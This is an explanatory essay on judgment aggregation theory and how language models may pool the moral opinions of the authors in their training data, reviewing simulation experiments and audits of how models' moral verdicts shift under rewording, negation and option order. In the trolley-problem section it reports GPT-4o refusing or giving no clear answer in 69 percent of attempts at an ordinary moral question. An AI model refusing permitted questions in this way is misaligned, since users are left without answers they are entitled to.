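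The set of p, q and the negation of r meets both conditions, since replacing p and q with their negations gives three propositions that can all be true. Dietrich and List prove that, on such agendas, only oligarchies satisfy universal domain, systematicity, deductive closure and unanimity preservation (if everyone submits the same set of judgments, the group adopts it). In an oligarchy, the group accepts a proposition exactly when every member of some fixed subgroup accepts it, and a dictatorship is the case where that subgroup has one member.

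With one oligarch from each of the three camps, the group would have no view on p, q or r. If anonymity is also required, the only oligarchy left is the one that includes everyone. This is the unanimity rule, which also yields no judgment on p, q or r. The two-thirds procedure avoids the theorem only because it isn't deductively closed.

A second version of Dietrich and List's theorem requires independence instead of systematicity, but it needs a more tightly connected agenda. Roughly, a chain of implications has to lead from each proposition to every other, with help from other propositions on the agenda. Two propositions and their conjunction don't meet this condition, and neither do p, q and r when the link between them is fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a veto rule, which accepts each of p, q and r only if all 100 annotators accept it and otherwise accepts its negation.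 This rule is complete, consistent, anonymous and independent, but here it rejects all three propositions, which is the outcome with the most disagreements.

### When people disagree along one line

A group can also keep majority voting and give up universal domain, if its members' opinions happen to fit a pattern that keeps majority verdicts consistent. One such pattern is unidimensional alignment, where the members can be ordered along a line so that each proposition's supporters are all on one side and its opponents all on the other. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the majority verdicts of an odd-sized group are then those of the person in the middle. In an even-sized group, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept, and only ties leave a proposition undecided. List also proves that, on aligned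 opinions, majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic procedure whose verdicts are consistent, deductively closed and complete apart from ties.

The 100 annotators can't form such a line. Thirty of them accept everything, 36 accept only p, and 34 accept only q. For p's supporters to be together at one end and q's at the other, the 30 who accept everything have to stand in the middle. But they are also the only supporters of r, so r's opponents are on both sides of them.

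If the 34 rejected q as well as p, the majority's verdicts would be consistent. The line would run from the 30 who accept everything, through the 36 who accept only p, to the 34 who reject everything. The 50th and 51st people would both be among the 36, so the majority would accept only p.

Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. List describes a weaker condition called value restriction, which requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that nobody accepts together. The annotators would meet it if any one of their three camps were missing. The exact requirement is weaker still, since each minimally inconsistent set need only contain at least one proposition that lacks a majority.

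Several theorists of democracy hope that discussion will align people's opinions, and List reports some evidence that it does. He doesn't expect this to work everywhere, because even experts with no conflicting interests can remain in deep disagreement. Most of the people whose writing makes up a training corpus never discussed anything with each other, so any alignment among them would have to come from something else, such as a shared political divide.

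### Who chooses the premises

The premise-based procedure needs someone to decide which propositions are premises, and Mongin says this can be tricky. In the example, logic gives some reason to choose p and q, since any combination of verdicts on them is possible and each combination settles r. No other pair has both properties, because accepting r commits a person to accepting p and q.

But this depends on which propositions the agenda contains. Suppose a developer asks about p and a new proposition, that p and q are either both true or both false. These two are also logically independent, and together they settle q and r. The annotators accept p by 66 to 34 and reject the new proposition by 70 to 30, which implies that q and r are both false. The new proposition is artificial, but it shows that the same opinions can lead a premise-based procedure to opposite verdicts on killing animals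 for food.

People may also dispute the link between the premises and the conclusion. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment aggregation under constraints*, point out that the majority verdicts are consistent if the premises are necessary for the conclusion but not sufficient. Someone who thinks that killing such beings is generally wrong, but allows an exception for food that people need to survive, might deny that p and q settle r. Dietrich and List suggest putting such a link to a vote when it is unclear whether it should bind the group.

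This can make the premise-based procedure look worse. Suppose the 30 annotators who accept both p and q reject the link, and therefore reject r. The link still passes with 70 votes, p with 66 and q with 64, so the procedure derives r even though none of the 100 annotators accepts it.

Mongin reports a theorem, which he proved with Dietrich, showing that the problem is general. On agendas like this one, where the link counts as a premise, no procedure can give complete and consistent verdicts if it also treats each premise independently, avoids giving one person control of all the premises, and respects unanimous judgments on every proposition. Mongin considers respect for unanimity a reasonable demand. A defender of the premise-based procedure could reply that the annotators judge r false for different reasons, so their agreement is partly a coincidence. The theorem doesn't apply to the original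 example, where the link is fixed.

People also disagree about what a group owes its members. Pettit argues that a group's decisions should follow from reasons it has decided on collectively, which favours voting on premises. The opposing view, which Dietrich and List describe as minimally liberal in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), is that a group should decide only on outcomes and let its members keep their reasons private. In ethics, people are often surer about a particular case than about any principle that would explain it, so they might want the case to count as the premise.

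### Which procedure is more likely to be right

Bovens and Rabinowicz used Condorcet's jury theorem to compare how well the two procedures track the truth. According to the theorem, if each person is more likely than not to answer a yes/no question correctly, and people err independently, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

List explains what happens when a conclusion depends on two premises. Suppose that each person judges each premise correctly with probability 0.65, and that their errors on the two premises are independent. If both premises are true, a person accepts both, and therefore the conclusion, with probability 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42. A majority will then probably reject the true conclusion, and this becomes more likely as the group grows. Voting on the premises avoids this, because the majority is likely to be right about each one. Voting directly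 on the conclusion also becomes reliable if each person's probability of judging a premise correctly is above about 0.71, the square root of one half.

With 101 people and a reliability of 0.6, the majority judges both premises correctly about 96 percent of the time. But if both premises are true, a direct vote on the conclusion gets it right less than 1 percent of the time. If the conclusion is false, a direct vote almost always rejects it, so the conclusion-based procedure rarely produces false accusations of wrongdoing.

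The argument rests on assumptions that may not hold for moral questions. If people are right about a premise less than half the time, larger groups are more likely to be wrong about it. The model also derives each person's judgment on the conclusion from their judgments on the premises, so it leaves out people who judge cases more reliably than principles. Finally, the argument requires moral propositions to be true or false regardless of anyone's opinion, which List notes is controversial.

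The 100 annotators don't fit the model well either. If their judgments on p and q were independent, about 42 of them would accept both and about 12 would reject both, but 30 accept both and none reject both. The jury theorem therefore gives little reason to trust the premise-based verdict here, although the verdict could still be right.

List also describes a version in which different people judge different premises. Specialists in animal minds might vote on p while others vote on q. This makes use of expertise, but it gives whoever appoints the specialists another way to influence the result.

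### Voting strategically

Premise-based voting gives people a reason to misreport their opinions. The 34 annotators who accept only q think that killing animals for food is not wrong, but their votes for q help produce the verdict that it is. If 14 of them pretended to reject q, it would get only 50 votes and fail, and the procedure would reject r. In the French case, the reactionaries and the radicals would each have had a similar reason to lie about a premise.

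Dietrich and List call a procedure manipulable if, in some situation, a person can make a collective verdict match their own judgment by misreporting their other judgments. They prove that, under universal domain, a procedure is not manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A procedure is monotonic if extra support for a proposition never causes the group to stop accepting it. Conclusion-based and supermajority voting are not manipulable. Premise-based voting is manipulable on the conclusion but not on the premises.

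The distance-based procedure also fails, and in the example it is easier to manipulate. If just three of the 30 annotators who accept everything pretended to accept only q, the margin for p would fall from 32 to 26, below the 28 for q, and the procedure would accept q and reject p. The three would gain q but lose p, which they also believe, so they would lie only if they cared more about q.

An opportunity to manipulate a vote matters only if someone wants to use it. Dietrich and List find that people who care about the group's reasons have no incentive to lie under premise-based voting. If people care only about the outcome, premise-based and conclusion-based voting produce the same judgments in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by voting differently, and this removes much of the case for choosing one procedure over the other.

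Most people who wrote web text did not know anyone would train a model on their opinions, so they had no reason to misstate them to influence it. Annotators might have such a reason if they knew that a developer would use their answers about p and q to settle r.

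## An experiment with simulated authors

The theorems describe what a language model would do if it pooled people's judgments one sentence at a time. It is hard to check whether training on the web makes a model do this, because nobody knows what the web's millions of authors believe. Betz and Richardson avoided this problem by simulating small societies of authors with consistent opinions. They generated a corpus of texts from each society, trained a new language model on each corpus, and compared the models' beliefs with the authors'. The models were small versions of T5, the model family behind Delphi, and they learned an artificial language.

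### Two hundred tennis players

The language has 200 names and two verbs, R and S, and every sentence puts one of the verbs between two names. One can read the names as tennis players, R as "is taller than" and S as "is shorter than", assuming no two players are the same height. Then "a R b" means the same as "b S a" and contradicts "a S b". If a R b and b R c, then a R c. These rules are just enough for a discursive dilemma, because "a R b", "b R c" and "c R a" cannot all be true, although any two of them can.

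Each author ranks some or all of the players, believes everything that follows from that ranking, and has no opinion about the other players. The authors in a society agree on how to rank a fixed share of the 200 players (none, a quarter, half or three quarters), and the rest of each ranking is random. In half of the societies, authors can state any comparison they believe. In the other half, they can compare only players who are fewer than 50 places apart in their ranking, so a reader has to infer the rest. Each society has 5, 15 or 25 authors, which makes 24 combinations of settings. There were five societies for each combination, so 120 societies and 120 models in total.

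Each society produced 101,000 short texts, split equally among its authors. The authors wrote only what they believed and drew conclusions from it within the text. A text might state that player 2 is taller than player 1, that player 9 is shorter than player 1, and therefore that player 2 is taller than player 9. The models started from random weights and learned to fill in gaps in these texts and to continue them.

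Betz and Richardson measured a model's belief in "a R b" as the probability it gave to R when the verb was blanked out. They compared this belief with the sentence's vote share, in which an author who accepted the sentence counted as 1, one who rejected it as 0, and one who had no opinion or could not express it as one half.

### How closely the models followed the votes

The table gives the mean squared deviation between the models' beliefs and the vote shares. The four columns on the right sort the sentences by how many authors held an opinion they could express. The dash marks a group with too few sentences.

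| Comparisons authors can state | Authors | None | Up to a third | One to two thirds | Over two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 0.179 | 0.106 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| All | 15 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| All | 25 | – | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| Under 50 places | 5 | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.017 |
| Under 50 places | 15 | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| Under 50 places | 25 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.010 |

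Where more than two thirds of the authors expressed a view, the deviation was between 0.010 and 0.024, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 to 15 percentage points. The match was best in societies with restricted comparisons. Their authors have fewer different sentences to write, so each sentence appears more often in the corpus.

A model that has learned nothing and always answers one half provides a benchmark for these figures. If 25 authors decided every comparison by tossing a coin, the vote shares would scatter around one half with a variance of 0.01, so this model would also have a deviation of 0.010. On comparisons where all authors agree, the vote share is 0 or 1 and the model's squared error would be 0.25. The averages in the table mix unanimous and divided sentences, so they suggest that the models learned a good deal, but they don't show how closely the models matched opinion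 on divided questions, where dilemmas arise.

When no author expressed a view, the vote share is one half by definition. The models trained on five authors were typically more than 40 points away from it, out of a possible 50, so they were nearly certain about questions that nobody in the corpus had addressed. If most authors put one player near the top and other authors put another player near the bottom, it is reasonable to guess who is taller. But a model that does so is using judgments about other sentences, which breaks independence. People ask models many moral questions that few authors have discussed in the same form, and this experiment gives little reason to expect sentence-by-sentence voting on those questions.

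### Counting contradictions

Betz and Richardson measured inconsistency using sets of three sentences that cannot all be true. For each set, they added the model's two lowest degrees of belief and counted a sum above 1 as a violation of transitivity. Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints. Betz and Richardson applied the same test to the vote shares, and the violation rates for beliefs and vote shares correlated at r = 0.54 across the 120 societies.

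The test comes from fuzzy logic and is stricter than probability theory. It amounts to treating "A and B" as exactly as credible as the less credible of A and B. Coherent probabilities, like the annotators' vote shares, only have to add up to 2 or less across the three sentences. One of the paper's examples of a violation is a set of beliefs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to exactly 2. These could be the vote shares of a society in which everyone accepts two of the three sentences, with 50 percent rejecting one, 30 percent another and 20 percent the last.

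The test is also stricter than a check for contradictory majorities. Beliefs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 fail it, because 0.4 and 0.7 add up to 1.1. But with a cutoff of one half, the model would reject the sentence at 0.4 and accept the other two, which is consistent. If very many authors ranked the players independently and at random, 12.5 percent of these sets would fail the test, but all three sentences would have a majority in only about 4.4 percent. A model that violates one in five constraints would therefore give contradictory yes/no answers less often than that.

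In societies with restricted comparisons, the vote shares can fail the test even if nobody disagrees. Suppose that every author ranks a above b and b above c, but that a and c are too far apart to compare directly. "a R b" and "b R c" both have a vote share of 1. Nobody can write "a R c" or deny "c R a", and silence counts as half a vote, so "c R a" gets one half instead of 0, and the two lowest shares add up to 1.5. If all authors had the same ranking of all 200 players, about 6 percent of the constraints would fail for this reason. Such failures come from the way silence is counted, not from a discursive dilemma.

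Betz and Richardson found that, other things being equal, models were less coherent if they had learned from restricted comparisons. Pooling could be the cause, but so could a model's failure to infer "a R c" from "a R b" and "b R c".

### Other explanations of the correlation

Betz and Richardson conclude that the models' incoherence comes from sentence-by-sentence aggregation, "for lack of an alternative explanation". The correlation of 0.54 is evidence for this, but it means that the violation rate in the votes accounts for only about 29 percent of the variance in the models' violation rate, so something else must account for the rest.

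Over-confidence cannot explain this if it treats yes and no alike, because it would not change how often the test fails. Most of the models were over-confident, with more extreme beliefs than the vote shares justified. (The exceptions were models trained on many authors who strongly disagreed, which were under-confident.) But whether two beliefs add up to more than 1 depends only on which side of one half each is on and, if they are on different sides, which is further away. Making both beliefs more extreme in the same way changes neither of these. A model that only exaggerated its society's vote shares would therefore have exactly the same violation rate as the society, although each violation would be larger.

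So the unexplained variance must come from errors that differ from one sentence to another. One possible source is that some authors repeat their opinions more often than others. An author who ranks 50 players has 1,225 pairs to write about, while one who ranks all 200 has 19,900. If both can state every comparison and write equally many texts, the first repeats each one about 16 times as often. A model that follows the frequency of sentences in its corpus would give that author more weight on those sentences, while the vote shares count each author once. The model would still be aggregating opinions, but without weighting authors equally. The errors could also come from failure to learn or from guesses about sentences that nobody wrote.

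Part of the correlation could have a different cause. When the authors share more of the ranking, there are fewer conflicts in their votes, and the model also gets more unanimous sentences, which are easy to learn. Societies whose authors share much of the ranking would then have low violation rates in both the votes and the models, even if the models' remaining errors were unrelated to voting.

Comparing individual sets of sentences would be a better test. If pooling causes the contradictions, a model should violate mostly the same constraints as the vote shares do, not just a similar number. The paper reports the correlation only for whole societies.

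### Equivalent sentences and word order

The simulation was also a good way to test the prediction that pooling creates contradictions among three sentences but not between two. Every sentence in the language has one exact equivalent, and a model that only pooled judgments would believe the two equally. The main text of Betz and Richardson (2022) doesn't report whether the models believed equivalent sentences equally.

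Betz and Richardson (2023) come closer in their follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They trained 60 new models, each on texts by 15 authors, and measured the difference in belief between equivalent sentences. They give the values in a supplementary figure and report in the main text only that further training improved this group of consistency measures. That improvement suggests the models had not previously treated equivalent sentences exactly alike.

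The follow-up also reports that a model's beliefs in a sentence and its negation added up to 1, as pooling predicts. This is weak evidence for pooling, because the method almost guarantees the result. The negation of "a R b" is "a S b", so the researchers read both beliefs from the model's probabilities for the same blank. If the model gives nearly all the probability to the verbs R and S, the beliefs must add up to about 1. There is no similar guarantee when someone asks a chatbot whether an act is wrong and later asks whether it is not wrong.

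Another result is harder to explain by pooling. The researchers placed other sentences in front of the one they were testing and changed their order. A coherent believer would give the same answer either way, but Betz and Richardson report that the models often did not before any further training. The simulated authors' opinions don't depend on the order in which someone lists them. So even when every author is consistent, a model can be sensitive to how a question is presented in a way that counting votes would not explain.

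The new models also violated transitivity, some of them in more than 15 percent of cases. The test differed slightly this time, requiring that if two sentences entail a third, belief in the third must be at least the product of the beliefs in the other two. The vote shares of the 100 annotators would also fail this test, since 0.66 times 0.64 is about 0.42 and only 30 percent accept r. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this constraint is an additional requirement, not a rule of probability.

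### Training a model on its own conclusions

The second half of the 2022 experiment tried to remove the contradictions. The inspiration was reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which people revise their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit together. Each model went through four separate runs of 600 steps, and every step had the same parts:

1. Draw 200 prompts from sentences that the model strongly believes.
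2. Let the model continue each prompt in five ways, which gives 1,000 texts.
3. Discard malformed sentences. Of the rest, keep only those from texts that contain at least six well-formed sentences and that score in the top 15 percent, where the score reflects how probable the text is according to the model.
4. Blank out the verbs in these sentences and train the model to restore them.

Nobody checks the logic or decides which sentences are premises. If the method works, it is because the models have learned to write arguments. Suppose that a model believes "a R b" and "b R c" but also "c R a". Given "a R b" as a prompt, it might continue with "b R c" and then "a R c", because the authors it learned from argued this way. Training on that text strengthens its belief in "a R c" and so weakens its belief in "c R a". When Betz and Richardson analysed the generated texts, they found far more sentences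 that followed from earlier ones than sentences that contradicted them. They also found some sentences to which the model had assigned a low probability.

In models trained on 15 authors with very different rankings and restricted comparisons, the violation rate fell from about 15 percent to under 4 percent. Control models went through the same procedure with texts from their original corpus and did not improve as much, so extra training alone does not explain the result. The gains were largest where the authors disagreed most. With 25 authors, models trained on the more divided societies ended up with fewer violations than models trained on the more harmonious ones.

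The models' beliefs must have changed relative to each other, because a uniform loss of confidence would leave the number of violations unchanged, for the same reason that sharpening does. The beliefs of over-confident models did move sharply towards one half at first, usually too far, but then they gradually became more extreme again, in some cases more extreme than the vote shares.

The models may have come to place all players on a single scale. A model that gives every player a score, and bases each comparison on the difference between two scores, can never fail the transitivity test. Such a model would have stopped treating each comparison as a separate vote. Betz and Richardson don't report whether this happened.

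They describe the final beliefs as epistemically superior, but the simulation shows only that the models became more consistent and settled into a stable set of beliefs. It contains no true ranking of the players, so it can't show that the models became more accurate. The models that gained most in consistency also moved furthest from the beliefs they had learned from their authors.

In the follow-up, Betz and Richardson tested how such models respond to new information by giving each one a sentence that contradicted a ranking all its authors shared. Models that continued to train on their own texts accepted the sentence and adjusted related beliefs, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Models that trained only on the new sentence also accepted it, but the rest of their beliefs became incoherent.

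### From the simulation to natural language

The artificial language has no moral vocabulary, and its authors, unlike real ones, are perfectly consistent, always sincere and equally productive. They also use both wordings of a claim equally often, so the simulation rules out the possibility that different people use different wordings. This helps to isolate the effect of pooling, but it does not show how much pooling matters when the other causes are present.

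Later papers on the coherence of models' probabilities, such as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), cite the follow-up, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The closest later test is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), for which Krestnikov trained models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Like today's chatbots, these models predict the next piece of text, while T5 also fills in gaps.

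A model that matched the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the correct one got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent, but smaller models did not give it more than half.

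Moral disagreement is probably more like the systematic errors, since people on each side tend to apply the same principle to many cases. That would favour the idea that models reproduce vote shares on moral questions. But when one type of systematic error affected only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution came out ahead, with 55.6 percent in the largest model tested. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The experiment didn't test whether answers to connected questions were consistent with each other.

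### Preference tuning as a Borda count

Developers also tune deployed models, unlike the simulated ones, on raters' choices between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a score u to every answer, so that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). The model then learns to give answers with high scores. If raters disagree and the scoring system has no data on who made which choice, the scores have to combine their opinions somehow.

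Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this method ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and scores that can take any value. In a small simulation, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the average benefit to the raters.

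The Borda count breaks independence, and therefore systematicity. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to whether killing animals for food is wrong: "yes", "no" and a refusal to answer. Fifty-five like "yes" best and the refusal least. The other 45 like "no" best and "yes" least.

| Answer | Preferred to "yes" | Preferred to "no" | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
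| "No" | 45 | – | 100 | 72.5 |
| Refusal | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 |

"No" gets the highest score, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer "yes" to "no". Now suppose the other 45 come to dislike the refusal even more than "yes". The average for "yes" rises to 77.5, "no" stays at 72.5, and "yes" wins. The verdict changes because some raters think differently about the refusal, although none has changed their mind about whether killing animals for food is wrong.

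Each answer has a single score, so ranking answers by score can't produce a circle. In the example of the three patients, where the majorities do form a circle, each patient averages 50 percent, so all three tie.

However, this doesn't make answers to different questions consistent. If raters only compare "yes" with "no", there are just two answers to rank, so the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. Tuning on the preferences of the 100 annotators would then reward a model for accepting p and q but rejecting r, unless the scoring system happened to generalise from one question to another.

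## Audits that reword, reorder or negate the same moral question

Betz and Richardson's simulated authors used both wordings of a claim equally often, and the models trained on their texts never faced a multiple-choice question. Users and researchers ask deployed models moral questions in many forms. Several audits measure how often a model's verdict changes when the form of a question changes but its content supposedly stays the same.

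Most of these audits compare only two answers at a time. If each member of a group is consistent, the group's majority verdicts on two questions can't contradict each other. So if a model often contradicts itself when a question is reworded, reordered or negated, and does so more often than when the question is repeated unchanged, pooling one group's opinions can't be the cause.

The first audits used models that are long out of date. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed models on moral scenarios, including 680 where the right choice is not obvious, and measured how consistently each model chose. *SaGE* (Bonagiri and colleagues, 2024) scored how consistently models answered paraphrased moral questions. Also in 2024, Zhou and colleagues examined whether models can reason within a given moral theory.

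### Small edits and paraphrases

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had a language model rewrite each one in eleven ways. Four other models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

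Three of the rewrites were small edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two others changed the point of view. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original post. The last column of the table gives the noise floor, the share of original posts on which the three runs did not all produce the same verdict.

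| Model | Small edits | New point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the flips from small edits are largely noise. The comparison is a bit generous to the models, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new run has to depart from the usual verdict. If a model wavers between two verdicts, the chance that one new run departs from the usual verdict is between one third and two thirds of the chance that three runs are not unanimous. A fairer baseline for all four models is therefore about 3 to 6 percent. Small edits probably do have some effect, but not much, and a removed sentence may occasionally have mattered.

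Newer models also handle paraphrases well, though the evidence is limited. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their reasoning modes on and off. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in both modes. With so few pairs, each of these rates is uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Repeating an identical prompt three times also changed the verdict on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios in the full test, so a single mismatched pair could be due to chance.

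Pooling predicts the matching answers to paraphrases, but any model that understood the questions would also give them, so the result doesn't favour pooling over other explanations.

### A change of narrator

The two changes in point of view had a much larger effect. One version, which stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. The other told the story in the third person and flipped 27.3 percent. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the small edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

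These flips are contradictions only if the proposition stayed the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all preserved the core moral conflict. But the same conflict can raise different questions. Someone can be partly at fault without being an asshole, so a consistent person could answer no to the forum's question and yes to "Am I at fault?". Verdicts tended to shift from blaming one party to blaming everyone or no one, which fits this reading.

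Changing the narrator may also change the evidence. A reader who hears about a quarrel from one of the people involved has reason to wonder what the other would say, but has much less reason to when an outside narrator presents the same events as facts. It would be sensible for a judge to trust the two accounts to different degrees.

Another rewrite from the same audit has this problem more obviously. A man whose girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine asks whether he was wrong to question her decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The facts of the quarrel were the same, but the new ending showed that he had no doubts about his behaviour. van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat such rewrites separately, because a change of verdict could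 be a reasonable response to new information.

I would not count the flips from a change of narrator as strong evidence against pooling.

 The next group of tests leaves both the story and the question alone.

### Order, labels and instructions

Verdict changes are harder to justify when only the presentation of the question has changed. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They also found that the presentation of options had confounded earlier studies of models' moral judgments, and concluded that those studies' findings could not be upheld.

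Not every model is sensitive to order. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The table gives the percentage of yes answers in 100 attempts at each version.

| Model | "Should I?", yes or no | "Should I?", no or yes | "Is it morally permissible?" |
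|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 86 | 94 | 97 |

Reversing the order of "yes or no" changed no model's share of yes answers by more than 12 percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and the answers also drifted over time. GPT-4o had said yes to the same prompt 30 percent of the time nine days earlier, and its answers changed more over those nine days than they did when the options were reversed.

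The jump from 14 to 99 percent is not a contradiction, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o also rarely answered no to the original question. In 69 percent of attempts it refused or gave no clear answer, which Himmelreich attributes to safety behaviour triggered by a request for advice.

GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to the trolley question even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". A researcher who asked the question only once would have recorded that answer as a firm moral view.

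Verdicts depend on the instructions as well as the options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 100 of the original posts and asked their four models to explain themselves before giving a verdict, instead of giving the verdict first, as before. This changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model, changed 22.5 percent overall and 39 percent for GPT-4.1.

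These rates are not directly comparable with the 8.3 percent noise floor because the 100 posts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. They included many posts where GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts flip especially often. Still, GPT-4.1's rate is ten times its noise floor. Asking for an explanation first might prompt more reasoning and change a model's verdict for good reason, but moving the instructions adds nothing new to reason about.

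### Yes, no and doing nothing

The most useful evidence on yes/no answers comes from Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, which compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with human participants. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to the models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. A second study used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas with 474 new participants, and a third used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

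The models preferred inaction, and they tended to answer "no" even when rewording the question made "yes" mean what "no" had meant. People also preferred inaction, but less strongly, and they didn't share the bias towards "no". 404 Media reported that on the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between the yes and no versions was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

A preference for inaction is not always a contradiction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 scenarios, each in two versions with opposite outcomes if the decision-maker does nothing. In one scenario, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether you will have your friend do it, and the second asks whether you will stop your friend, who is about to do it. Someone who answers no both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in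 the second.

Eight models answered no to both versions in between 6 and 55 percent of scenarios. If a model tossed a coin for every answer, it would say no twice in 25 percent of scenarios and yes twice in another 25 percent. Gemma-3-12B said no twice in 55 percent and yes twice in under 1 percent, so it clearly wasn't answering at random. But the two versions ask about different acts, even though the possible outcomes are the same, so a person who thinks that causing a death is worse than allowing one, or who doesn't want to interfere with a friend's decision, could say no twice without contradiction.

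The bias towards "no" is harder to defend. A model that answers no to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" might favour the word "no", favour whichever option comes last, or be reluctant to affirm anything. Huang (2026) separated these causes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations.

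The method reverses one feature of the question at a time. Swapping "approve" for "oppose" and varying the printed order of "yes" and "no" separates the effect of the answer word from the effect of its position. Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant which answer, to test whether a model prefers to affirm or deny a proposition regardless of the answer word. Huang calls this preference "verdict attachment".

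| Model | Yes/no bias | Due to the word | Due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning effort | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The bias in the first column is the sum of the next two, apart from rounding. If "approve" and "oppose" are opposites, a model's rates of answering yes to the two questions should add up to 100 percent. Sonnet 4.5's bias of −0.91 means they added up to only 9 percent on average, so it said no to nearly everything when the prompt listed "yes" first. This bias toward "no" disappeared with neutral labels. The two Claude rows rest on fewer usable answers than planned, so their exact values are less certain.

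GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. It looked almost unbiased with yes/no answers, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm both that it approved and that it opposed, and the two rates added up to about 142 percent. The same preference appeared with other sets of labels. It fell to +0.32 and then +0.22 as reasoning effort increased. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar preference, so the problem persists in some of the newest models, although all the biases were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

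### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested negation on 16 models with 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model has to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Each model answered every version 30 times.

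Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing the robbery if it agrees that the man should commit it or disagrees that he should not. They call this measure a proxy. Across the 14 dilemmas, endorsement by four small models rose from 24 to 77 percent when the researchers added "not", which means the models agreed with the original wording 24 percent of the time and disagreed with the negated wording 77 percent of the time.

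| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four models from Chinese developers | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models mostly rejected both statements. The US models' agreement rates for the two statements add up to nearly 100 percent on average, but the total is far from 100 on some dilemmas. In the robbery dilemma, they agreed 40 percent of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2 percent of the time that he should not.

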